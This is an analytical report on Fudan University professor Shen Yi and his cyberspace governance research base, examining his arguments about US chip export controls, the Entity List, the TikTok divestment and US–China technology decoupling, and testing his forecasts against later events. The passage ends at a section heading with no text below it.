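# Shen Yi and Fudan University's cyberspace governance base on US–China technology competition

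## Who is Shen Yi, what is the Fudan base, and which US measures do they discuss?

Shen Yi (沈逸) is a professor of international politics at Fudan University in Shanghai who comments on American technology policy for a large Chinese audience. He also directs Fudan's research base on international cyberspace governance ("the base"), a policy institute that is part of a program of China's internet regulator and education ministry.

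Since 2019 the United States has restricted what its own companies, and many foreign ones, may sell to Chinese technology firms. Washington cites national security, but Shen sees the restrictions as an attempt to hold China back. He expects them to backfire, because Chinese companies that lose access to American products will gain both a motive and a market for making their own. The Chinese government calls this goal self-reliance, which means making key technologies at home so that foreign restrictions cannot stop the country's industries. Shen's fullest known statement of the argument is a 2022 report on US semiconductor policy, written with Mo Fei, then a doctoral student at Fudan.

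### The base

The base's Chinese name is 复旦大学网络空间国际治理研究基地, literally "Fudan University research base for the international governance of cyberspace". It studies the rules that states make, or fail to agree on, for the internet and the data that crosses it. In July 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the Ministry of Education selected the base as one of ten such institutes nationwide, according to the Fudan Development Institute, the university think tank that houses it.

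It has several English names. Fudan currently uses "International Research Institute of Global Cyberspace Governance", but in a September 2020 credit line the Fudan Development Institute (2020) used "Cyberspace International Governance Research Institute in Fudan University". The English-language newsletter ChinaTalk, which published translated excerpts of the 2022 report, uses "Centre for International Cyberspace Governance". That version is easily confused with the *Center for International Cyberspace Governance*, a different body that the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS) opened in the same year.

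Shen has also signed work as director of a "Research Center for the Governance of Global Cyberspace". This centre is probably separate from the base, because the author's note to one of his 2020 newspaper articles lists him as director of both a cyberspace governance research centre and the base. Texts he signed as the centre's director are therefore not necessarily the base's work.

The Fudan Development Institute dates from 1993. It published an annual report on China's development until 1996, resumed operations in 2011, and now manages the university's think tanks and does its own research. Its Chinese brochure for 2026 lists 28 research bodies it has "incubated". The brochure places the base among those that coordinate and support the rest, and describes it as having now formally begun to operate as an entity in its own right. That wording suggests that for some time after 2018 the base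 was mainly a designation with a director.

Little is public about who works at the base. The brochure names only Shen, and most of the entry describes plans for a narrower set of research topics, a network of officials, companies and academics, and more cooperation abroad. Mo Fei was a research assistant there in 2022. The September 2020 publication is credited jointly to the base, the Fudan Development Institute and a third Fudan body, the China Institute for Cyberspace Strategy. The 2022 report came out under the Fudan Development Institute's name, although both authors worked at the base. Most of what circulates abroad as the base's position is its director's own.

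The base has clear links to government, but their details are obscure. The brochure labels the base's name in brackets with 中央网信办, the office of the Communist Party's commission on cyberspace, which is also called the Cyberspace Administration. Wang Huning, who later joined the Party's top leadership, was one of the scholars who shaped the base's parent institute at the start. The institute reports close working relations with the General Office of the Party's Central Committee and the Party's Central Policy Research Office, and its staff regularly attend government consultations.

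*Tongji Base for Research on International Governance of Cyberspace* (2021), from another Shanghai university, describes more fully what the 2018 designation can involve. The Tongji base carries out projects commissioned by the Cyberspace Administration and sends the regulator regular newsletters about its work. It has also written papers on topics set by the Central Committee's General Office. Its researchers have studied Shanghai companies, including the chipmaker SMIC, for internal reports that the city government praised. Fudan's descriptions of its own base mention no commissioned work of this kind, so assuming the same arrangement there would be a guess. The Fudan base does exist at the state's invitation and means its research to be useful to officials. Nothing public shows that the regulator orders or approves what Shen writes about chips.

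### Shen Yi

Shen is a professor in Fudan's School of International Relations and Public Affairs. The university lists his research fields as information technology and international security, how information technology and media relate to diplomacy, and national information security strategy. He is a political scientist, and his writing on semiconductors is more about what governments want and can organise than about how chips are made. According to an undated biography from PubAffairs Bruxelles, a Brussels policy forum, he also directs Fudan's centre for the study of the BRICS countries and holds a non-resident post at the China Cyberspace Institute. The biography also lists him as "Director" of the Chinese Association for Cybersecurity, which may be a loose translation of a seat on its council.

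Few academics in this field have as large an audience as Shen. In autumn 2022 he had almost two million followers on Weibo, China's main microblogging platform, and regularly produced videos and opinion pieces on international affairs. By February 2023 he had more than two million, according to *The 'Spy' Balloon and US-China Relations*, a post in Sinification, the newsletter of Thomas des Garets Geddes, who also translated the 2022 report. *The Strategic Game among Major Powers and the Cyberspace Security Situation*, a commentary by Shen (2020), appeared on a Shanghai government website under a Chinese headline that called him a 战略up主, internet slang for someone who uploads videos, in this case about strategy.

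Des Garets Geddes considers Shen one of China's more hawkish scholars. Shen has also written about being interrogated by the FBI and losing his US visa in 2018, which is relevant to his perspective on Washington.

Shen's social media persona is combative. In the spring of 2021, the Party commission that oversees the police and courts published a Weibo post comparing a Chinese rocket launch with the funeral pyres of India's coronavirus epidemic. Hu Xijin, then editor of the nationalist tabloid *Global Times*, thought it improper for official accounts to mock India. Shen called the comparison "very good" and attacked Hu's position in coarse language, according to China Digital Times, a site that tracks the Chinese internet.

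### Three kinds of text

Shen's views appear in research reports, in opinion pieces and videos under his own name, and in short press quotations. Some of these are much stronger evidence of what he thinks than others.

A research report is the best evidence of a considered view because it gives authors room to set out premises, deal with complications and cite other people's work. The 2022 report does all three, drawing, for instance, on an American think tank's doubts about US chip subsidies. But it has two authors, and readers can't tell which of them wrote a given sentence. English readers also depend on excerpts that a translator chose, shortened and glossed in brackets. The report ends with advice to the Chinese government, so it aims to persuade as well as analyse.

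Signed opinion pieces are shorter and closer to the news, but each gives its author's views without mixing in anyone else's. A good example is Shen (2020), *安全隐私 治理绩效 AI时代各国如何取舍* (roughly, "Security, privacy and governance performance: how countries choose in the age of AI"), which filled a page of Shanghai's *Xinmin Evening News* on 23 July 2020. Shen asked why technology had helped some countries more than others against Covid-19. He pointed out that the United States, the birthplace of the internet, had less than 5 per cent of the world's people but 26 per cent of confirmed cases and 23 per cent of deaths. He concluded that inventions only make better governance possible, and that people and sovereign states decide whether it is achieved.

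He then compared two ways of tracing infections. China's health codes pulled location data from phones into a central system, which worked well but raised new problems of privacy and data security. In European designs, nearby phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth, and Shen judged that this gave up some effectiveness to protect privacy.

The *Xinmin* article is not about chips, but the 2022 report, published two years later, shares its premise that a state's capacity to organise decides a technological contest. The report also expresses doubt that Washington has enough of that capacity. Since the same idea appears in a newspaper column and a research report, on different subjects and for different readers, it is reasonable to treat it as a settled conviction, which the column alone could not establish. Shen signed the article as director of the base, but it is a personal essay, not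 an institutional statement.

Like the opinion pieces, the videos and Weibo posts are among the less careful sources. They are good evidence of what Shen wanted a mass audience to hear on a given day.

Press quotations are the weakest evidence of a speaker's views, because a reporter picks only a sentence or two, often to represent one side of an argument. The Hindu's *Sympathy or schadenfreude*, a news story on the India dispute, quoted Shen this way, as the voice against Hu. Such a quotation can show when a speaker held a position, but it seldom includes the reasons for it or any qualifications the speaker may have added.

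Des Garets Geddes remarked in Sinification that published expert opinion in China on the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 naturally tended to follow the official line because the subject was so sensitive, and that this was true of Shen. US technology sanctions are also a sensitive subject, so his public texts show which arguments he chose to make within those limits but are poor evidence of any doubts he kept to himself.

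### The US measures

Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The US Commerce Department administers the controls most relevant here. They cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Advanced chips are the main example.

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which suppliers may not send controlled US items without a licence. For many of the Chinese companies on it, officials refuse licences by default. The list restricts what a company can buy, but does not by itself stop it from selling its own products in America or elsewhere.

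US export controls ordinarily cover goods that were made in the United States or contain enough American parts. The foreign direct product rule also lets the United States control foreign-made goods with no American parts, if the maker used specified US technology or software, or equipment derived from them. A chip factory in Taiwan that runs American machines may need US permission to supply a customer in China. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment or design software, the rule reaches most of the world's advanced chip industry.

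The CHIPS Act is a 2022 US law that provides more than $50 billion in federal subsidies for chip manufacturing and research in the United States. Companies taking the manufacturing subsidies must agree not to significantly expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years.

Decoupling is the partial or complete separation of US and Chinese technology supply chains, markets and research. Jon Bateman judged in the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022) that a partial decoupling was already well underway, with the US government as a primary driver and Beijing an active participant. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, wrote in the foreword that people in Washington agreed on some separation, but that he could not find out whether they meant to cut 15 per cent of the ties or 85 per cent.

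Bateman sorts American policy into "defensive" measures that restrict China, such as export controls, and "offensive" ones that build up the United States, such as the CHIPS Act. He also warns against lumping the restrictions together as "sanctions" or "blacklists", because they rest on separate laws and do different things. For example, SenseTime and Hytera, two heavily targeted Chinese firms, had no restrictions in common when he wrote. Chinese and American commentary tends to blur these differences, and a forecast about "US sanctions" is hard to check without knowing which measure its author meant.

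Five measures mark out the years from 2019 to 2024:

- **May 2019:** The Commerce Department puts Huawei, the telecommunications equipment maker, on the Entity List.
- **May 2020:** The department widens the foreign direct product rule to cover chips that foreign factories make to Huawei's designs.
- **August 2022:** President Biden signs the CHIPS Act.
- **October 2022:** The Commerce Department restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Shen and Mo had apparently finished their report the month before.
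- **April 2024:** President Biden signs a law that requires TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's US business or see it banned.

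## Why did the 2022 report expect US chip policy to fail?

Shen and Mo's report, "From 'Prevention' to 'Containment'", is about the securitisation of American semiconductor policy. Securitisation means treating an economic or technical matter as a question of national security, so that exceptional measures seem justified. Shen and Mo think Washington now puts its fear of China ahead of cost, efficiency and the market.

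Shen and Mo were writing mainly about the CHIPS Act, then a month old, and a restriction, made public on 1 September 2022, that stopped the American designers Nvidia and AMD from selling their most powerful AI chips to China. According to the translator's note in ChinaTalk, they knew that the Biden administration was planning further limits on AI and chip manufacturing, but not what the rules of 7 October would contain.

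The 2022 report cites a September report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. If that was *Rewire*, published on 19 September 2022, the report citing it was still being written less than three weeks before the October rules appeared. The Chinese original is hard to find, so the translated excerpts are the main evidence.

### Chips as an outlet for anxiety

Shen and Mo say China wants to grow stronger, raise living standards and improve its international position through peaceful development, while the United States wants to "lock up" that rise and keep China dependent. They therefore see the contest between the two countries as one of economic development and domestic governance rather than a traditional military or hegemonic struggle. They argue that Washington has mistaken it for a "technological battle" and assumed that a series of technology policies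 can win it quickly and cheaply.

In Shen and Mo's account, chips matter so much to Washington because it has few other means of pressure. China is too deeply embedded in world trade for the United States to repeat its Cold War strategy against the Soviet Union. Advanced semiconductors are one of the few things the United States can still withhold that would hurt China, so officials restrict them when worry about China builds up. Each new restriction relieves the worry for a while and lets officials claim at home that they have done something. Then the worry grows again until it drives them to add more restrictions. Shen and Mo call these additions to the embargo compulsive. They also say the subject is technical enough for a small group of politicians in Washington to control the debate.

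Events up to September 2022 fit this picture fairly well. In an article he co-wrote that month for ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, Sam Bresnick reported that the number of Chinese companies on the Entity List had quadrupled since 2018 to nearly 600. Refused export licences rose from 177 to 526 between 2020 and 2021. In July 2022 news broke that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had produced 7-nanometre chips with tools designed for the older, less advanced 14-nanometre generation. Within weeks the Commerce Department told American equipment makers that it would widen its export bans.

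An anxious government might behave like this, but so might a calm one that wanted to keep China behind and saw the gap narrowing. In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying ahead was not enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. In *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压* (roughly, "US chip containment of China from a geo-technological perspective"), Zhao Minghao (2023), a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies, treats the speech as an important change in strategy. He describes US policy as more deliberate than the 2022 report does, combining measures at home with pressure on allies, and short-term steps with long-term ones. The restrictions alone can't show which description is right. The rest of Shen and Mo's argument doesn't depend on whether the US government was anxious, because a carefully planned policy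 can also backfire.

### Weak factories and reluctant allies

Most American chip companies are "fabless", meaning that they design chips and pay other companies, largely in East Asia, to make them. Shen and Mo attribute the weakness of American manufacturing to this business model and to the loss of industry that began in the late twentieth century. They doubt that one law can reverse the decline. They consider the roughly $50 billion in the CHIPS Act clearly too little to rearrange a global industry, and they cite CNAS as saying that the money would not close the cost gap with East Asia.

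Zhao's figures help to test this. A factory for chips of 5 nanometres or below costs $15–20 billion, so the Act's $52.7 billion would pay for about three. But Washington planned to cover only 5 to 15 per cent of companies' capital spending and draw in $200–400 billion of private money, so the sum looks less hopeless than Shen and Mo suggest. However, Morris Chang, the founder of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, put the cost of an American factory 50 per cent above that of a Taiwanese one. A 15 per cent grant covers less than half of that difference, and tax credits or customers would have to cover the rest.

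Shen and Mo think customers will matter more than subsidies. They expect production to stay mostly where it is if buyers won't pay extra for chips made in America. They also consider Washington's record of organising large strategic industries since the 1980s unpromising. Still, they say only that the CHIPS Act has yet to prove itself and that one "cannot exclude" a burst of excitement followed by business as usual.

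The United States also needs help from its allies, and Shen and Mo see it as asking them to make sacrifices for America's benefit. Washington wants their companies to build factories in the United States and stop supplying China. South Korea sells more chips to China than to any other market, so it is ambivalent about "Chip 4", the group Washington was trying to form with South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. Taiwan invests in American factories to win political favour, but it does not want the United States to become self-sufficient. Many Taiwanese hope the world's dependence on their chips, the so-called silicon shield, will help protect the island. Washington had also pressed ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan to stop selling China certain machines for printing circuits onto silicon, and the Japanese had refused.

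ChinaFile made a similar point about allies, arguing that Japanese, Dutch and South Korean equipment makers would lose billions in sales and that leading chipmakers might build factories without American technology if Washington pushed too hard. However, reluctance among allies would hinder US policy less than outright refusal. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can threaten a foreign factory's access to American machines without the agreement of the factory's government. It has less hold over companies that make such machines themselves, so it relies more on allies' consent to restrict their sales. Japan and the Netherlands both announced controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, although the Dutch rules did not cover some of ASML's older models.

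### How a ban could help Chinese suppliers

Even if Shen and Mo are right about all these obstacles, American policy might still do China lasting harm. Their most distinctive claim is that the restrictions help Chinese companies. Those companies already made many of the products concerned, but American rivals sold better and more mature ones. When a ban removes those rivals, Chinese buyers turn to local suppliers, which then earn more and can spend more on research. (The point about research comes from the translator's bracketed summary of Shen and Mo's view.) Shen and Mo find it ironic that the US government, rather than the Chinese one, has shut American companies out of the Chinese market.

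The argument was common in the autumn of 2022, and some Americans accepted it. Gregory Allen set it out and called it sound in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which CSIS, a Washington think tank, published that October. The reasoning was that Chinese AI chip designers could not win customers because their products were worse than Nvidia's, and could not improve fast enough because they had too few customers. By one brokerage's estimate, Nvidia made 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China. Its customers were also tied to CUDA, the Nvidia software on which they had built their programs. A ban would break this circle by sending Nvidia's former revenue to Chinese companies.

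Lu Feng of Peking University made a related case in *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, arguing that China's chip companies should buy from and sell to one another, and that American controls would make that decision easier. Investors seem to have expected something similar. Wu, King and Savov (2022) reported for Bloomberg that shares in Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, rose more than 30 per cent in the two days after the September curbs. The rise was a bet on future sales and was not evidence of whether Cambricon's chips would improve.

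Chinese chipmakers had large potential sales at home. China's chip market was worth $192.5 billion in 2021, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023), but production by companies headquartered in China equalled only about 6.6 per cent of consumption. Each further percentage point would bring them almost $2 billion a year. The September restrictions covered only the most powerful AI chips, so they could shift only a small part of this market to Chinese suppliers.

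An example with invented numbers shows when the mechanism works. Suppose Chinese customers spend $10 billion a year on AI chips, $9.5 billion with an American supplier and $0.5 billion with a Chinese one. The Chinese company spends a fifth of its sales on research. Washington then bans the American chips. Customers cancel some projects but still want to spend $6 billion on Chinese chips.

| Invented case | Chinese supplier's yearly sales | Its research budget |
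|---|---|---|
| No ban | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Ban, and the supplier can fill every order | $6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Ban, but its factories lack the equipment to make more than $1 billion of chips | $1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Ban, but its chips are too weak for most buyers | $0.8 billion | $0.16 billion |

If the Chinese supplier can fill its orders, its research budget grows twelvefold. If it lacks machines, it can't turn most of the orders into revenue. If its chips are too far behind, customers use old stock, smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad instead. Even a twelvefold increase doesn't guarantee that the supplier will catch up. If the American company still sold $40 billion of chips outside China and also put a fifth of that into research, it would have $8 billion a year to spend, against the supplier's $1.2 billion.

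### Will, money and machines

The Chinese state can add its own money to these budgets, and Shen and Mo put great weight on its determination to do so. They argue that an export ban succeeds only if the target country's political will is so weak that it gives up the industry as soon as the ban is imposed. They say China has strong political will and an "unmatched" capacity for industrial policy.

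China's will to make its own chips predates the American controls. Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025) dates China's turn to self-reliance in chips to 1999, with a faster push after American pressure grew. In 2015 the government set a target of meeting at least 70 per cent of China's chip demand from domestic production by 2025. Yet Nvidia still dominated the Chinese market for AI chips in 2022, because the government had not persuaded customers to accept worse products. A ban leaves them less choice, which is probably the best reason to think that the controls added to a policy China already had.

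China's determination and spending had produced disappointing results before the controls. In 2022 China held less than 1 per cent of the market for chip design software and for semiconductor tools and materials, according to ChinaFile, and Beijing was investigating officials at its main state chip fund. CNAS concluded from the history of several countries that heavy spending alone has rarely built a successful chip industry, which applies to Chinese subsidies as much as to American ones. Shen and Mo can reasonably reply that Chinese companies could buy most of the foreign chips and tools they wanted for much of this period, so the record is weak evidence of what happens once they can't.

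Extreme ultraviolet lithography comes closer to a fair test. These machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and export controls had already kept them out of China. SMIC worked around the ban by making 7-nanometre chips with older machines, but China had not produced a replacement for the banned ones. The ChinaFile article questioned how many of SMIC's chips worked and whether it could make them in quantity, and suggested that this breakthrough might be its last. Bresnick and his co-author noted that China had built missiles and nuclear weapons after losing Soviet help in the 1960s, but thought that chips had not followed that pattern. One likely reason is that an army will pay almost any price for a working missile, while a phone company needs millions of affordable chips.

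The October controls targeted this weakness. Allen argued in a piece for CSIS that the September policy made little sense alone, because it would have helped Chinese designers, and that the new rules completed it. They restricted American software for designing advanced chips. They barred factories anywhere in the world that used American technology from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers. They also cut off American equipment for advanced factories in China, along with the technicians who install and repair it, and restricted the components Chinese companies would need to build such equipment themselves. The Chinese suppliers in the invented example would therefore lack the machines to fill their new orders.

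Allen thought that a Chinese equipment industry without American components would have to repeat seven decades of American work. He also noted that China had been buying far more equipment than it needed because it expected the controls, and that nobody yet knew how much the stockpile would help. Shen and Mo's condition for American success, a lack of political will, leaves out the technical difficulty of developing the equipment. A determined government can fund research into a lithography machine indefinitely without knowing when the machine will work.

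### How long is the "medium to long term"?

Shen and Mo expect the restrictions to create "real obstacles" for the affected Chinese industries, and they concede that the United States still leads overall in cutting-edge technology. They write that the United States will have a window to move ahead in AI, advanced manufacturing and other fields while China repairs the damage. They doubt that it will use that time well, because doing so would require effective domestic policies as well as export bans.

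This is a significant concession. If a few years' lead in AI helps a country gain further advantages, Washington could get much of what it wants from a temporary lead, even if Chinese chips eventually catch up. Zhao cites the view that American measures can slow China's development but not completely stop it. Officials who wanted only a delay could accept that judgement and still consider the policy a success.

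Shen and Mo expect China to benefit in the "medium to long term" but don't say by what year, so a bad year for Chinese chipmakers can't refute them. They also move from a modest forecast to a very ambitious one. Some Chinese suppliers will almost certainly gain sales when their main competitor has to leave. It is much less certain that they will match that competitor's technology, or that China's production capacity will then let it completely rewrite "the rules of the game", as Shen and Mo expect. Higher sales would support only the first prediction.

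### What they advised Beijing to do

Shen and Mo tell Chinese policy analysts to stay calm and to study the gaps between an American policy's aims, contents and results. They want the government to develop more precise countermeasures while keeping China open to the world. They say China should use access to its market, and the profits American companies make there, as leverage and "when necessary, a strategic weapon". Lu also recommended using the market to influence the scope of the controls.

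Zhao agrees that China should combine self-reliance with openness, but he is more guarded. Shen and Mo call the possible outcomes "truly exciting", while he tells Beijing to prepare for the worst and stresses China's heavy dependence on imported equipment, materials and advanced chips. The ChinaFile article shared the Fudan scholars' doubts about broad controls, but on that basis it advised Washington to work with allies to tightly restrict the most advanced tools and allow exports of older ones. This advice relied on the belief that the existing controls on those advanced tools were working.

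China had leverage in 2022 because American chip companies relied on sales there. Zhao cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that a complete ban on chip sales to China would cost these companies 37 per cent of their revenue, some of which pays for their research. According to ChinaFile, a planned ban on equipment for making chips below 14 nanometres threatened 25 to 30 per cent of sales at Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker.

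But the advice conflicts with the forecast. Each time a Chinese customer switches to a local supplier, American companies have less business in China to lose, so Beijing has less to threaten. Chinese controls on supplies that America needs avoid this problem, and *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) attributes Washington's later softening to China's restrictions on rare earth exports.

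## What has Shen said about Huawei, the Entity List, TikTok and decoupling?

Outside the 2022 report, most of Shen's traceable writing on US technology policy is about TikTok. He wrote about the app for the *Global Times* in September 2020 and for its Chinese-language website, Huanqiu, in March 2024. A commentary from February 2023 and an article from July 2026 are about US–China relations and world politics more broadly. He published all four under his own name, and no separate statement by the base on these subjects has been found.

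### Huawei and the Entity List

Shen has very probably discussed Huawei in his videos and on Weibo, but no written statement by him on the company or the Entity List has surfaced outside the 2022 report. In that report, he and Mo attributed US chip restrictions in general to anxiety about China's rise. The reasons American officials gave for each measure provide a rough check on that explanation.

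The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 on suspicion of breaking sanctions rules, according to the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Washington also called the company a national security risk, which Huawei repeatedly denied, as China Daily's *US ban on Huawei harms global scientific cooperation* reported at the time. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025), a think-tank study that is very critical of the controls, traces the American measures to cybersecurity concerns.

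Huawei could still have its own chip designs made abroad until the US Commerce Department widened the foreign direct product rule on 15 May 2020. Analysts told Caixin that the target was HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design unit, and that Huawei might have to cut it back sharply or abandon it (*Huawei's Chip Dreams in Crosshairs of Latest U.S. Assault*, 2020). A further rule on 17 August added 38 foreign affiliates to the Entity List, bringing the number of listed Huawei companies to more than 150, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It also replaced a temporary licence for some dealings with a much narrower permission.

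In May 2025 the department announced guidance on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. As first announced, the guidance treated using the chips "anywhere in the world" as a violation of US export controls, China Daily reported.

The Commerce Department added other Chinese organisations to the list for different reasons. In October 2019 it added 28 companies and agencies, including the AI firms SenseTime and Megvii, and accused them of taking part in repression and "high-technology surveillance" in Xinjiang, according to Fortune (2019). In December 2020 it added 77 more names, most of them in China. Covington's *Commerce Department Adds 77 Companies and Individuals to the Entity List* (2020) lists SMIC and the drone maker DJI among them.

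Shen and Mo's explanation fits some of these measures better than others. A government that only wanted to punish sanctions violations would have little reason to target a company's chip designs, or to object when a customer in a third country uses its AI chips. Those steps look like attempts to limit Huawei's development. The Xinjiang listings are harder to explain as fear of a technological rival, since some of the 28 were government agencies, which don't compete with American companies.

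### The TikTok deal of 2020

On 6 August 2020 President Trump cited national security to ban TikTok, and he then ordered ByteDance to give up its interest in the app's US operations. A commentator for the Carnegie Endowment (2020) thought it unclear whether TikTok threatened national security. The commentator also found it ironic that Washington, which had long complained that China made American companies hand over their technology, was now doing something similar.

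Beijing responded with new export controls on two key technologies that TikTok used, the South China Morning Post reported. On 19 September Trump approved a compromise in principle. A new American company, TikTok Global, would run most of the app's business worldwide, and Oracle would take 12.5 per cent of the company and Walmart 7.5 per cent.

Shen's article appeared in the *Global Times* two days later. Reuters quoted him as writing that Trump's approval could be seen as a reversal of the August order. He credited a "concerted effort" by the Chinese government, ByteDance and forces inside the United States. The Star's *Beijing has a role in new Tik Tok deal, says Chinese professor* (2020) put the Chinese government's role in its headline. Shen also said that Wall Street interest groups might directly check the administration if it tried again to block the deal.

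Whether Trump had backed down depended on the deal's terms, which the companies disputed. ByteDance said it would own 80 per cent of TikTok Global and transfer no algorithms, although Oracle could inspect the US app's source code. Oracle and Walmart said that Americans would hold a majority and that the new company would possess all of TikTok's technology. Shen's reading was fair if ByteDance's account was correct. The deal never closed, so neither account was tested, nor was the forecast about Wall Street. Shen later described the 2020 campaign against the app as unsuccessful.

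### The divestment law

Shen wrote about TikTok again in March 2024, just before the House of Representatives voted on a bill that would give ByteDance six months to sell it. His article, *强制剥离TikTok,美国衰败的又一例证* (roughly, "The forced divestiture of TikTok, another example of America's decline"), starts from the claim that a hegemon anxious about its own decline is the greatest threat to the international system. He thought the bill was more direct than the measures of 2020 and called its purpose plunder, since ByteDance would have to sell TikTok cheaply to a buyer the US government approved of or see it banned.

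He dismissed the security threat as 莫须有, an old phrase for a trumped-up charge. By his summary, the Americans reasoned that China is a competitor and ByteDance is Chinese, so ByteDance may not own TikTok. He also warned that if the bill succeeded, Congress would set a precedent requiring any company to divest once Washington decides that its parent's home country is a security threat.

According to DFRLab's *What the TikTok ban and Xiaohongshu's brief popularity reveal about US-China relations* (2025), American officials and lawmakers mainly worried that the Chinese Communist Party might get sensitive data about American users and that someone might manipulate the algorithm to skew what Americans see. Shen complained that there was no real evidence, which would be a strong reply to an accusation of past misuse but is a weaker reply to a warning about future risk. A better objection would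 have been that the United States has few general protections for personal data, so forcing the sale of one app leaves much of the problem in place. DFRLab itself recommended protections covering many apps, including Chinese ones.

His account of the bill's politics has held up poorly. He described it as a parting gesture by its sponsor, Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who had fallen out with his party and was not seeking re-election. But wide majorities of both parties passed the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The law is also narrower than the rule he feared, because it covers only apps and websites controlled from a few countries that US law treats as adversaries, not companies in general.

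Shen's description of the motive for the ban is hard to tell apart from the official Chinese one. DFRLab found that, as the ban approached, Chinese state media portrayed it as an attempt to stifle more innovative Chinese platforms, and left out the Chinese censorship and data rules that have led several American platforms to leave China or stay away.

### Who owns TikTok now

TikTok went dark in the United States late on 18 January 2025, a day before the legal deadline, and came back the next day. Trump, who took office on 20 January, suspended enforcement of the ban for 75 days. American and Chinese negotiators later worked out a deal in Madrid. On 25 September Trump signed an order declaring that the deal complied with the 2024 law, and officials valued the US business at $14 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs TikTok Order With US App Valued at $14 Billion* (2025).

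The order required Americans to own a majority of the new company and limited ByteDance and its Chinese affiliates to less than 20 per cent (Internet Governance Project, 2025). It also required the new company to operate the algorithm and "trusted security partners" to retrain and monitor any recommendation models that use American data. The deal closed in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Americans hold most of the seven board seats, and Chatham House's *Deal reached on TikTok* (2026) described a formal split between the US app and the global business.

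No published judgment by Shen on this settlement has surfaced, but its terms are relevant to his charge of plunder. TikTok claims more than 200 million American users, so $14 billion comes to about $70 a user, which looks cheap. But the buyers didn't get the whole business. Trivium China's *China secures favorable terms in TikTok deal* (2025), citing Chinese media, reported that ByteDance would keep full ownership of the company that runs TikTok's US advertising and e-commerce. If so, a low price for the rest would hurt ByteDance much less than the forced sale Shen described.

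### Does the chip argument work for an app?

A chip ban clears American competitors out of the Chinese market. By Shen and Mo's own logic, a TikTok ban would be industrial policy for Silicon Valley, because it would remove a Chinese company from the American market, most likely to the benefit of American rivals such as Instagram and YouTube.

When TikTok briefly shut down in the US in January 2025, hundreds of thousands of Americans, and perhaps as many as 3 million, moved to another Chinese app, Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), some of them explicitly to protest against the ban. The number of US users fell sharply once TikTok was back, and by the end of the month engagement with the main "TikTok refugee" hashtag was below 0.2 per cent of its peak. This shows how easily people go back to an app they prefer, though a one-day outage can't show what a permanent ban would do. A company that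 has rewritten its software for a Chinese chip has much more reason to stay with its new supplier, and Shen and Mo's mechanism depends on lasting sales of that kind.

Bargaining power was also more evenly divided over TikTok. The United States controlled access to American users because it could forbid app stores to carry the app, while China controlled the export of the algorithm that made the app valuable. Either government could block a sale, but neither could get everything it wanted alone. This fits Shen's 2020 claim that Beijing had helped shape the outcome, although Reuters did not quote him explaining how.

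World Finance's *A TikTok deal China will love* argues that Beijing can still decide what the algorithm licence covers and how often the American version gets updates, even though Oracle oversees daily recommendations. On this view, the United States still depends on China, but in a different way.

But the self-reliance argument should apply to Americans too. If a ban on American chips gives Chinese engineers a reason to make their own, a restrictive licence gives the new TikTok company a reason to write its own algorithm. Its staff will already be operating the current one, and American competitors have built similar systems. Beijing's hold over the app will therefore probably weaken over time, as Washington's hold over chips would if Shen and Mo are right.

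The question now extends well beyond TikTok. In October 2026 the Chinese government published a draft that would ban the export of 14 more AI, biomedicine and solar technologies and restrict another 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The government says the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country.

### Decoupling, from Trump to Biden and back

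Shen has said less on record about decoupling itself. After the Chinese balloon incident of February 2023, he forecast that relations would find it "very difficult" to return to a healthy path for the foreseeable future. He held Washington mainly responsible, according to the translation in Sinification. The forecast covers the relationship as a whole but not the extent of any technology decoupling.

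Shen (2026), *以共商共建共享作答时代之问* (roughly, "Answering the question of our times through consultation, joint effort and shared benefits"), is his most recent article on the wider subject and is even more general. It came out on 28 July in the newspaper of China's national political advisory body, and Fudan reposted it in August. Shen, who signed it as director of the base, writes that unilateralism and protectionism are rising, that beggar-thy-neighbour choices damage everyone's interests, and that no country should put its own rules above international law. Chinese readers would probably take his criticism of "hegemonic bullying" as aimed at Washington, but he names neither the United States nor any of its technology measures. The article takes its theme from a speech by Xi Jinping and uses standard official phrases, so it is poor evidence of what Shen himself expects from decoupling.

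He had a recent example. Days earlier, the Pentagon had added Fudan to a research blacklist, extending US restrictions beyond institutions linked to the Chinese military (Frontado, 2026, *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities*).

Shen's tone became more pessimistic between the first Trump administration and Biden's. In 2020 he thought American business might restrain the White House. In 2024 he noted that the White House, which had earlier declined to comment on the TikTok bill, now approved of it. The occasions were very different, though, because he was welcoming a deal in the first article and attacking a bill in the second. His basic view of American motives seems to have stayed the same. In 2024 he wrote that the pretext was "still" national security, and he treated the two campaigns against TikTok as one story.

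The second Trump administration is hard to reconcile with that explanation. If anxiety about decline drives US policy, it should push successive presidents in roughly the same direction, but Trump tried to ban TikTok in 2020 and then kept it running in 2025, after Congress had voted to force a sale. Shen's older explanation, that American interest groups can change a president's position, fits these events better. American investors could profit from a sale but not from a ban. Trump also saw a benefit for himself, telling the app's young users when the deal closed, "I saved TikTok, so you owe me big."

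## How have the forecasts fared?
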